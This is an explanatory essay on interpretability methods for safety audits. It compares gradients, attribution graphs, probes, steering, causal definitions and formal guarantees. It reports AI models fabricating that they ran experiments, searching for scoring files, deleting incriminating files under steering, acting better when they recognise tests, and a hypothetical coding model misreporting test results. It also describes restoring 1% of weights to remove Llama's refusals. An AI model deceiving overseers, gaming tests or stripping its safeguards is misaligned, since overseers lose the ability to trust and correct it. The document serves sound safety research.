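Before releasing a model, a developer may examine its activations as well as its behaviour, for example to check for internal signs that it recognises when it is being tested. Some tools for this compute derivatives, some intervene, and some do neither. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier reviews for often failing to distinguish clearly between methods that diagnose a model and methods that change it. The table sorts the main tools by what they compute.

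| Tool | What it computes | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution to features | How an output would respond if the slope at the current activations stayed constant | Local sensitivity |
| Attribution graph | The linear effect of one feature on another in a simplified copy of the model | Local sensitivity, which equals a direct effect inside the copy |
| Steering | The change in behaviour after adding a vector to the residual stream | Intervention |
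| Probe or feature monitor | Whether the activations contain a concept | Neither |
| Natural-language readout | A text description of an activation | Neither |
| Learned mask | Which components preserve a behaviour when the others are replaced | Mixture: joint interventions chosen by gradient descent |

Assessors often combine these tools. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes both using gradients to pick out "causally important" features and steering the model with feature vectors. Steering with a feature measures its effect, which a gradient only predicts.

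### Exact effects in a simplified model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it in four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with a large set of features, few of them active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
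2. Replace the MLPs with these features, and add constants that make up the difference from the real MLP outputs on this prompt.
3. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation's divisors at their values from the original run.
4. Compute the effect of every active feature on later features and on the output, then drop the features and connections with little influence.

Without the corrections in steps 2 and 3, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same top prediction as the original model on 50% of test prompts. With them, the copy matches the original's output exactly on the chosen prompt. The constants guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy reaches the output in the same way.

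The connection from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to it, leaving out paths through other features. This is the attribution-patching estimate for zero ablation with its sign reversed. Everything on the remaining paths is linear, so the estimate has no error in the copy. With the other features held fixed, removing s lowers t's input by exactly A.

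The effect on t's activation can still differ, because a feature is active only if its input passes a threshold. Suppose t has a threshold of 0.8 and receives 1.0 from one feature and 0.6 from another, so its activation is 1.6. Removing the larger contribution lowers the input by 1.0, which matches the graph. But the remaining 0.6 is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 1.6, to zero.

Fixing the attention weights leaves out more, because a feature that acts only by changing where a head attends gets a weight of zero, even if patching it would change the answer. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter in the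 list of options, but not to whatever identified 1945 as the right year.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. They compared prompts about a real person with prompts about an invented one to find such cases.

### Checking the graph against the original model

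To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model. They computed the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, held those outputs fixed, and let the later MLPs respond. The attention weights stayed at their original values.

On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. Both quantities ignore sign, so the correlation measures how well the graph ranks effects by size, but not how well it distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

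In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the copy and the original, then compared the responses layer by layer. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the original's response, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however the copy's response is scaled, so most of the error at this distance is in direction. The copy's response became less accurate over further layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the fixed normalisation, since the original model rescales a perturbed stream and the copy doesn't. They froze attention in both models, so the test doesn't measure errors from freezing it.

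Single connections are almost certain to pass such tests. With attention fixed, a connection has a fixed linear effect, so changing s moves t's input nearly as predicted even if the rest of the graph is wrong. The tests are informative when they check whether the change in t then affects later features and the output as the graph predicts.

One such experiment used the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Haiku contains separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate total. Reversing the sign of the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the features for the approximate total mostly intact.

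Reversing a feature is a larger change than removing it. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples to change the output meaningfully, and one group of features in another example had a clear effect only at −5 times its original value. A transcoder feature is never negative on a real input, so these negative values are unnatural. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an influence than for its size. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* can compute the direct effects and then set features to values the user chooses.

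### Probes and other readouts

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a prompt is a test, from a model's activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cutoff. High accuracy means the activations contain information about the label, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information, because training the probe doesn't involve differentiating the model's output or changing its activations.

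The three-unit network from the discussion of hidden pathways shows how a probe's accuracy can differ from a unit's influence on the output. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. A probe on the first unit predicts x perfectly, but that unit has no connection to the output, so its derivative and intervention effect are both zero. A probe on the second unit can't predict x because the unit is 0 for every input, although the derivative of the output with respect to that unit is 2.

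Feature monitors have the same limitation. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked sparse autoencoder features for concepts like deception, reward hacking and distress. Anthropic flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activation was in the 99th percentile of a reference set, and people reviewed the most concerning groups. In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. The transcript was worth reading, but the feature's activation didn't establish that the feature contributed to the search.

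Text descriptions of a model's activations are easy to mistake for explanations of its behavior. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an automated investigator uses a network that turns the activation at one token into a text description. In one coding session, an early version of the model reported that a strategy had won "in my runs", though it had run nothing. The description of its activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This suggests that the activations contained information about the fabrication, but it doesn't show what would have happened without that information. Anthropic had also warned in the Mythos Preview card that a similar tool can make up details.

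A model can also represent information that has little influence on its behaviour. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of tests has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos 5 from the same month describes interpretability evidence that the model "is aware" that some reckless actions are transgressive. As worded, this claim is about what the model represents during the action. Researchers would need a further experiment to find out whether the representation restrains the action, encourages it or does neither.

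Changing the activations along a probe's direction is an intervention, but it may not match the change that the probed signal itself produces. Suppose a signal s and an unrelated quantity n produce the activations (s + n, n). The output is twice the second activation, or 2n, so the signal has no effect on it. The best probe for s subtracts the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that vector to the activations lowers the output by 2, which makes the signal look influential. A real change in s moves the activations along (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

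The best direction for reading a signal from the activations can therefore differ from the direction in which the signal moves them. In this example, subtracting the average activations on two matched sets of prompts recovers (1, 0) if n has the same average in both sets. Many steering vectors come from this kind of subtraction.

### Steering away from signs of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* contains one of the more detailed steering experiments in a safety assessment. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, which raised the possibility that it behaved well only because it recognised the test. Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional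 scenario and one introducing a real one.

The researchers subtracted each vector from the residual stream at every token and let the model respond. They scaled all ten feature vectors to the same multiple of the stream's average size at that layer. They tuned the strength by hand to get a visible effect without garbled text, and excluded responses that a classifier marked as degenerate.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
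|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first dataset, every vector reduced mentions of a test. Ten randomly chosen feature vectors of the same size reduced them less and produced no misaligned actions in up to 1,000 responses. This is strong evidence that the largest effects didn't come from disturbance alone, although a rate of 1% is a single response. The random vectors are also a better match for the ten non-random feature vectors than for the four contrastive ones, which had different sizes.

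The earlier model Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the same prompts, slightly more than Sonnet 4.5 did even with the most effective vector. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the vectors, and some of them raised its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly, but not entirely, because it recognises tests.

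A vector's effect can still have more than one explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector could combine recognition of tests with a representation of ethical behaviour, though the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies such an action. Steering may have removed its recognition of a test, or it may have damaged its reasoning. Steering is known to affect general ability. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes steering that reversed unwanted traits after training but made the model less capable. In an earlier study with steering strengths from −20 to 20, Anthropic found that capabilities held up between −5 and 5 and declined significantly beyond that range.

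Steering also differs from ablation because it moves the activation by a fixed amount, whatever its starting value. If an activation is 2 along some direction, ablation sets it to 0, while subtracting 10 sets it to −8. If the model's response has a threshold at −5, steering changes the behaviour and ablation doesn't. The steering experiment shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but not that its usual value of 2 was responsible for the behaviour.

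Results for later models raise the same question about what a vector represents. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived emotion vectors from activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, steering with positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions, while steering with negative ones reduced them. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the card doesn't report emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. The vectors might therefore track something like an emotion, or only situations where that emotion is common.

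Steering at one strength can also miss an effect that reverses as the strength increases. *Split Personality*, a commentary on the same card, describes transgression features that promote transgressive actions at low activation and inhibit them at high activation. If that account is right, the derivative at low activation and the effect of strong steering would have opposite signs, and only testing a range of strengths would reveal both.

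### Gradients and interventions on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) tests the circuit a method finds by replacing everything outside it at once. It therefore scores both derivative-based and single-patch methods on the effect of a joint intervention, which neither measures directly. Researchers can develop methods on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a private one.

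This helps explain how the modified gradient from Edin and colleagues could outscore exact single patches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a competition on the benchmark produced further gains from combining methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

The method at the top of the leaderboard in the latest results optimises the joint intervention itself. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component a score and train the scores as follows:

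1. Pick a random number k of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component set to a blend of its normal and counterfactual values, using its weight as the share of the normal value.
4. Measure how well the original answer survives, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Because k keeps changing, the result is a single ranking in which each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls.

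Training in partly damaged states lets the method find redundant components, such as a and b in the OR gate M = a + b − ab. If the model also has a third component that does nothing, all three derivatives are zero in the clean run. At the start of training with k = 1, each weight is 1/3, so a and b are both 1/3. The derivatives with respect to a and b are then 2/3, while the third component's is still zero, so the first update raises the scores of a and b relative to the third.

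Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, a single plain gradient step gives scores equivalent to integrated gradients, apart from a shift common to all components and a weighting of the path. Further training changes the scores according to how components work together. The method therefore uses derivatives to guide a search over joint interventions. Its scores rank components but don't estimate the effect of patching each one alone.

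On the private test set, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so the circuits this method finds overshoot the model's logit difference several times over. The method is a large improvement at finding components that support an answer, but a circuit with that score isn't a faithful copy of the model.

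Arora and colleagues point out other problems with the score, which gives most of its weight to large circuits and gives even a random ranking about 0.25. They add a measure of how often circuits of different sizes still favor the original answer, with more weight on small circuits. On this measure, their method scored higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the component type.

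Their comparison of rankings also shows that simple gradients are weakest on MLP blocks. The poorly performing gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Real single patches and the stronger gradient methods gave rankings closer to Matryoshka attribution's. This matches the split between attention and MLP outputs that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found for attribution patching.

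### Finding the weights behind refusals

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights, to find which changes from safety training make a model refuse harmful requests. They blended the weights of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with those of its base model, rather than blending activations from two prompts. A judge model scored the answers to harmful requests, and they used reinforcement learning to adjust the ranking. They then restored the top-ranked 1% of weights to their base values.

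The table compares this with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. Higher scores on harmful requests mean more compliance. The benchmarks are GSM8K for maths and IFEval for instruction following.

| Model | Harmful requests | Maths | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| 1% restored, chosen by Matryoshka attribution | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 |
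| 1% restored, chosen by expected gradients | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| Base model | 52.7 | 4.0 | 27.5 |

Restoring the weights chosen by Matryoshka attribution removed most refusals with little loss of ability, and compliance was also high on a separate set of harmful requests. This is direct evidence that changing those weights is enough to remove most refusals. It doesn't show that only those weights could do so, because the search would stop at one sufficient set even if others existed.

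Restoring 1% of the weights also gave a higher score on harmful requests than the base model, which has all of its original weights. This may be because the partly restored model follows instructions better, so its harmful answers are more useful. But the search also rewarded compliance directly, and could have found a combination of old and new weights that complies more than either model. The size of the result partly reflects what the search was optimising, as it does with learned directions that have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

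## Which notion of causal importance a safety claim needs

The refusal experiment showed that changing 1% of the weights is enough to remove most refusals, but not that only those weights have this effect when changed. These statements sound similar but need different evidence. Safety claims often combine several such statements, and a measurement that supports one can be irrelevant to another.

### Five claims and what each requires

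| Claim | Quantity it requires |
|---|---|
| This component produced this output | The effect of changing the component on that prompt, with possible backups held at the values they had in the original run |
| Removing the component stops the behaviour | The total effect of the removal on the behaviour itself, with the rest of the network free to respond, over the prompts where the behaviour occurs |
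| No other route to the behaviour remains | The most of the behaviour that any input or change within scope can bring back after the removal |
| A monitor's reading is stable under small changes | The derivative of the monitor's score, or a bound on the score over a small region |
| A monitor's reading tracks what the model acts on across its range of use | How the reading and the behaviour change together when the underlying information changes by realistic amounts |

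A component can produce an output even though the model still produces that output without it. GPT-2 small's name movers write the correct name, but the model keeps about 89% of its margin when they are removed. Conversely, removing a component that every task depends on will stop almost any behaviour, even if the component doesn't specifically produce that behaviour. To separate the two cases, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, subtract the average damage to a model's other tasks from the damage to the task of interest.

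A monitor's stability is the only claim in the table that can be established from a derivative alone, at least for a linear probe. Suppose the probe's weight vector has length 4 and the score is 2 above the cutoff. Because the probe's slope is constant, a change of length d in the activation moves the score by at most 4d, so any change shorter than 0.5 is guaranteed not to reverse the reading.

A monitor can be stable without tracking anything, for example if it always returns the same number. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for steering a model's reasoning, starts from the observation that properties like truthfulness can be read from several attention heads, although only a few of them change the generated answer. A monitor attached to one of the other heads reads a copy of the information, which may match what the model acts on in every test and then diverge from it after further training or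 on a new kind of input. Changing only the copy and checking whether the answer stays the same would reveal this risk in advance.

### The case for interventions

The argument for basing safety claims on interventions is that these claims concern what would happen under a change, such as whether a model would still deceive a user if some feature were missing, and that an intervention makes the change and reruns the real network. The result therefore includes every threshold and compensating response that a derivative can miss.

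The first premise fits most of the entries in the table, though "this component produced this output" is about what actually happened. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an intervention makes one particular change, which may not be the change the claim is about.

In an example from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the correct option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the effects carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the lead by 24%. Most researchers would accept this as good evidence that the neurons carry the answer.

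But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead changed by about 1% at most. The activations are nearly the same across these questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depends on this constant output, but there is no sign that the neurons carry information specific to Paris. Setting them to zero can therefore support a claim about what happens when they are deleted, but a claim about the information they carry has to be tested with values from other questions.

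Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt can add information as well as remove it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies heads that push a model towards repeating the wrong name. The other prompt may also contain a name, so the apparent improvement could come from inserting a competing name. The study therefore replaces each head's output with an average over many control prompts. An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that real inputs never use, as happened with Liu and Chen's planted pathways. A claim about the effect of removing a component is therefore incomplete unless it states the replacement value.

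A second limit is that most studies change one component at a time. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models given images that conflict with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the model's answer on some examples, and on 85.5% of those, removing any single head was not enough to change it. In the smaller PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Removing a single head still typically cut the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, but a test that records only whether the answer changed would miss most of these effects.

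Testing every combination of components soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and each would need testing with different replacement values and prompts. A claim that covers every combination therefore has to rely on a partial search or a proof.

### The case for derivatives

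One advantage of derivatives is that a single backward pass gives a slope for every component, which matters because a dangerous mechanism could involve any of them. The slope is also computed at a state the model actually reached, so a badly chosen replacement value can't distort it. And some safety claims, such as the claim that a monitor is stable, concern small variations, which derivatives describe.

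A derivative-based method can cover every component and still miss a cause. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can have the same derivative as a component with no connection to the output. Still, a raw slope sometimes reveals a potential effect that removal can't. Removing one of Liu and Chen's silent planted units changes nothing on the benchmark prompts, but its slope is not zero, because the unit is wired to the output. Someone explaining a particular answer can ignore such a unit, but it matters to anyone asking what the model could do under other conditions.

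That use of the derivative has limits. Most silent neurons have a nonzero slope, so it would produce a long list of candidates. The slope also describes only what happens after the unit fires, not what would make it fire. The derivative with respect to the unit's input is zero because the input is below the unit's threshold, so a hidden trigger that has never been activated looks harmless by that measure.

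Even at a real activation, the derivative includes directions in which no real input moves the activation. Anders and colleagues showed that a designer can manipulate the derivative along those directions without changing the model's behaviour on the data.

Derivatives are best suited to small changes, but the smallest change a user can make to text is one token, which may move an activation a long way. A monitor that responds like the steep sigmoid discussed earlier could pass a derivative test and still reverse its reading when someone replaces a single word. To support a claim that a text monitor is stable, we therefore need to test actual word swaps or bound the change in its reading over a region large enough to contain them.

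### The firing squad

Neither measure settles what it means for a component to have produced an output when another component could also have produced it. Philosophers and computer scientists study this question as actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event rather than general tendencies.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, uses the example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain gives the signal, two accurate riflemen fire at once, and the prisoner dies. If either rifleman had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the prisoner. The usual test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. By that test, neither rifleman caused the death, but the captain did, because nobody would have fired without the signal. Ablating one component of a network applies the same test.

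This is overdetermination, in which several causes act and each would have been enough alone. An OR gate in a network can behave this way. Now suppose that B fires only if A does not. A fires and kills the prisoner, so B never shoots. This pattern is called preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as two routes that might each have sufficed, with only one of them engaged. Although A's shot killed the prisoner, removing it would not save him, because B would then fire.

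Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition that handles both cases. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use its latest version, in which a set of variables X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables in X had the values in question, and the outcome occurred.
2. Some change to X would have prevented the outcome while some set of other variables, possibly empty, stayed at the values they actually had.
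3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The variables held in place are known as a contingency, or as witnesses.

| Squad | A doesn't fire | A doesn't fire, and B acts as B actually did | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | Prisoner dies | Prisoner dies | A and B together |
| B is a reserve | Prisoner dies | Prisoner survives | A |

When B is a reserve who fires only if A doesn't, B actually stayed silent. Holding B silent and removing A's shot saves the prisoner, so A is a cause. When both fire, holding B's action fixed means B still fires, so removing A's shot alone doesn't save the prisoner. Only changing both actions does, so the cause is the pair, and each rifleman is part of it. Some accounts are looser. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) counts each of two arsonists as an actual cause when both drop a match and one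 match would have been enough.

Interpretability researchers already run this test when they measure a direct effect by holding later components at their clean values. A derivative can also help if the reserve reacts only past a threshold. A small change to A doesn't trigger the reserve, so the slope in the original run measures influence that a full ablation doesn't show.

*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a widespread consensus that no definition of a cause can work for every case, even though people's intuitions agree on very many of them. The Halpern–Pearl definition is still useful for an audit because it requires the auditor to state what was held fixed.

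### Missed causes in neural networks

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research adopted the simple test without accounting for its known exceptions. One exception is redundant causes, and another is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it.

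A claim about how a feature arises may need a different metric from a claim about what the feature does. A published circuit for Pythia-70M, a small language model, contained a feature that continues sequences like "1, 2, 3", but none of the components leading into it, because they had too little effect on the final answer. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the metric and found features for individual numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

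Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. Mueller replies that some kinds of behaviour may be stored redundantly more often than others, so the omissions would disproportionately hide those kinds. The second is that the rock-and-rifle examples are all-or-nothing, while effects in networks come in degrees. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a cutoff to decide which components belong to a circuit, which reduces those degrees to a yes-or-no decision.

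Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same thing, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected. The heads in the vision study fit that description.

In cases of preemption, ablating the main cause has no effect if the backup compensates fully, so simple ablations can miss both. Mueller is therefore too optimistic in saying that they would find the main cause and miss only the backup. In GPT-2 small, the backups even had the larger effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group alone, they measured an effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and 0.14 for the name movers themselves.

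Their remedy applies the Halpern–Pearl idea to networks. They patch a set of components while pinning some later ones at their original values so they can't compensate. With this change, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Since nobody knows in advance which components to pin, the method averages over random choices. This makes it a graded version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which needs only one suitable contingency to exist. A drawback of the averaging is that pinning later components also blocks a head's legitimate effects through them. To avoid scoring every possible set, they train the ranking by gradient descent, and they have applied it to the attention heads of models up to Llama-3.1-8B.

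An earlier response, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), searches for a circuit twice, once by removing components from the clean run and once by restoring them in the counterfactual run. It assigns edges that only removal finds to AND gates, edges that only restoration finds to OR gates, and edges that both find to "adders", whose inputs contribute independently. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. We would expect this if OR gates connect interchangeable parts.

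The method takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary search, which is much less than testing combinations would take. But we can't yet use it to estimate how common overdetermination is. One search algorithm found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, while another found mostly adders. The sorting also assumes that the two searches return the same number of edges, and it can put an adder in the wrong category if they don't.

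### Guarantees over a whole region

An intervention tests the effect of one change, and a derivative describes the effect of very small changes around one state. A third notion of importance relies on a proof that a property holds for every input, or every intervention, in a region.

The simplest such proofs pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a neuron computes h = ReLU(2x − 1). Then h lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and an output of 3 − h lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The output is therefore positive for every x in this range, including any values that a sample would miss.

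The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. Here h − 2x is always −1, but subtracting the ranges gives −1.4 to −0.6, because the calculation treats h and 2x as unrelated. Splitting the region at x = 1 and bounding each half separately narrows this to −1.2 to −0.8. Proofs are slow because the programs that search for them, called verifiers, repeat such splits until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

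In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) run an image model and a circuit from it side by side, and use a verifier to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small neighbourhood of the test images. For comparison, they build circuits with the same search but check each step only on the test images. The table shows how many of these comparison circuits stay within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood.

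| Dataset | Components in the model | Ordinary circuits that hold | Time per ordinary circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. In a second experiment, the guarantee covered replacing the components outside the circuit with any values that images in the region would give them. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held under this condition, and proving a circuit that held took 176 to 5,409 seconds. This directly addresses the dependence on a replacement value, though only in networks of at most 72 components.

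Hadad and colleagues also show that single removals can make unnecessary parts look essential. Suppose a circuit adds three bits, x₂, x₁ and x₁, and outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 otherwise. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one of the three bits can make the output wrong, so a test that removes one at a time would count all three as necessary. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output correct, so the circuit needs neither.

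They define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit in the rest of the model. This comes close to a formal version of "no other route remains". If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, then removing a group from the full model and finding that faithfulness fails is enough to show that the group is a blocking set. But they can prove that adding components has this property only if every mixture of reachable activations is also reachable, and Grant and colleagues' result on swapped coordinates shows how restrictive such a requirement is. A failure of faithfulness is also too weak for a developer who wants a behaviour gone, because it requires the outputs to differ too much on only one input, while the developer needs the behaviour to be absent on all inputs.

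Exact computation of actual causes is also limited by scale. Strobel and colleagues compute every minimal cause of a small network's prediction from yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income. Each input can be part of the cause, held fixed, or left free, so 28 inputs give 3²⁸, or 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. Their algorithm searches these within three minutes by ruling out whole groups at once. In 68.7% of their cases the prediction had more than one minimal cause, so even a complete analysis often can't identify a single cause.

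A different kind of certificate works for larger models. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit won't change if someone edits the set of examples used to find it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p.
2. Run any circuit-finding method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
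4. Keep a component only if its true selection rate exceeds a threshold τ, with 99.9% confidence.

The result is then certain to hold after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. The method works on ResNet-101, an image model with 3,840 candidate channels, and on all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. Reusing intermediate results kept its run time on ResNet-101 to 2.4 seconds per image class, compared with 1.0 for the uncertified method. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 13% of the edges instead of 30%.

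The largest certificates are less impressive than they sound. For one Greater-Than test, r is 59, but this requires p = 0.99. With 100 prompts in the dataset, each run uses one prompt on average, so it is unsurprising that changing most of the prompts makes little difference. More importantly, the guarantee covers which components the method selects, not what they do. On a set of deliberately difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% where the full model scored 7%, so they explain the model's answers poorly. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so one that always favoured that class would do well.

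None of these guarantees is close to supporting a safety claim about a current language model. However, a certificate for the choice of examples removes one common source of doubt, and Anani and colleagues expect it to extend to larger models. Proofs about behaviour will require faster verifiers.

### An audit claim

Suppose a coding model tells its user that all tests passed when two failed. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "concealing information" is active as the answer begins, and an auditor writes that this feature drives the deceptive answer.

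The word "drives" could mean that the feature produced this answer, or that removing it would make the model honest. If the developer plans to delete the feature, the auditor also needs to rule out other ways the model could produce the deceptive answer. If the plan is to raise an alarm whenever the feature is active, it matters most that the feature's activity tracks deception. The answer is deceptive only if the model represented the failures internally, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the answer was not a mistake.

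| Evidence | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| The feature is active in most deceptive answers | Undecided, since a feature can be readable without being used |
| The feature has a large derivative, or a strong link to the answer in an attribution graph | Undecided, but a good reason to run the patch |
| Giving the feature its value from a matched honest run makes the model report the failures | Justifies the claim for this answer, if the controls below find no effect |
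| Values from unrelated prompts, or equal changes to random features, work just as well | Weakens it, because general disruption explains the effect |
| Setting the feature to zero changes the answer, but values from matched prompts do not | Weakens it, because the model may need only the feature's constant level |
| Removal has no effect until later components are held fixed | Justifies "produced this answer" and counts against "removing it stops the deception" |
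| Removal has no effect, even with later components held fixed | Weakens it, though an overdetermined cause would give the same result |
| Strong steering against the feature makes the model honest | Undecided, because control over an answer doesn't show what the feature's usual value did |
| The patch works on new deceptive prompts and leaves other abilities intact | Justifies a general claim about removal |

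A patch that produces an honest answer might have supplied that answer rather than just removing the concealment. To check, the auditor can patch a run that had two failures with values from a run that had five. The patch removed the concealment if the model reports two failures, but supplied the answer if it reports five.

Yavuz ran several of these controls in experiments modelled on a published demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models and chose 12 neurons for each question, but did not test Goodfire's neurons. Copying in the chosen neurons' values from a simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate step, made the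 models prefer that step in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

The claim is less well supported than it first appears, because values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the correct answer's lead by 85% to 92% in the median case. Much of the effect was therefore disruption that did not depend on matching content. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer alone, so it is misleading to call the 12 neurons *the* cause.

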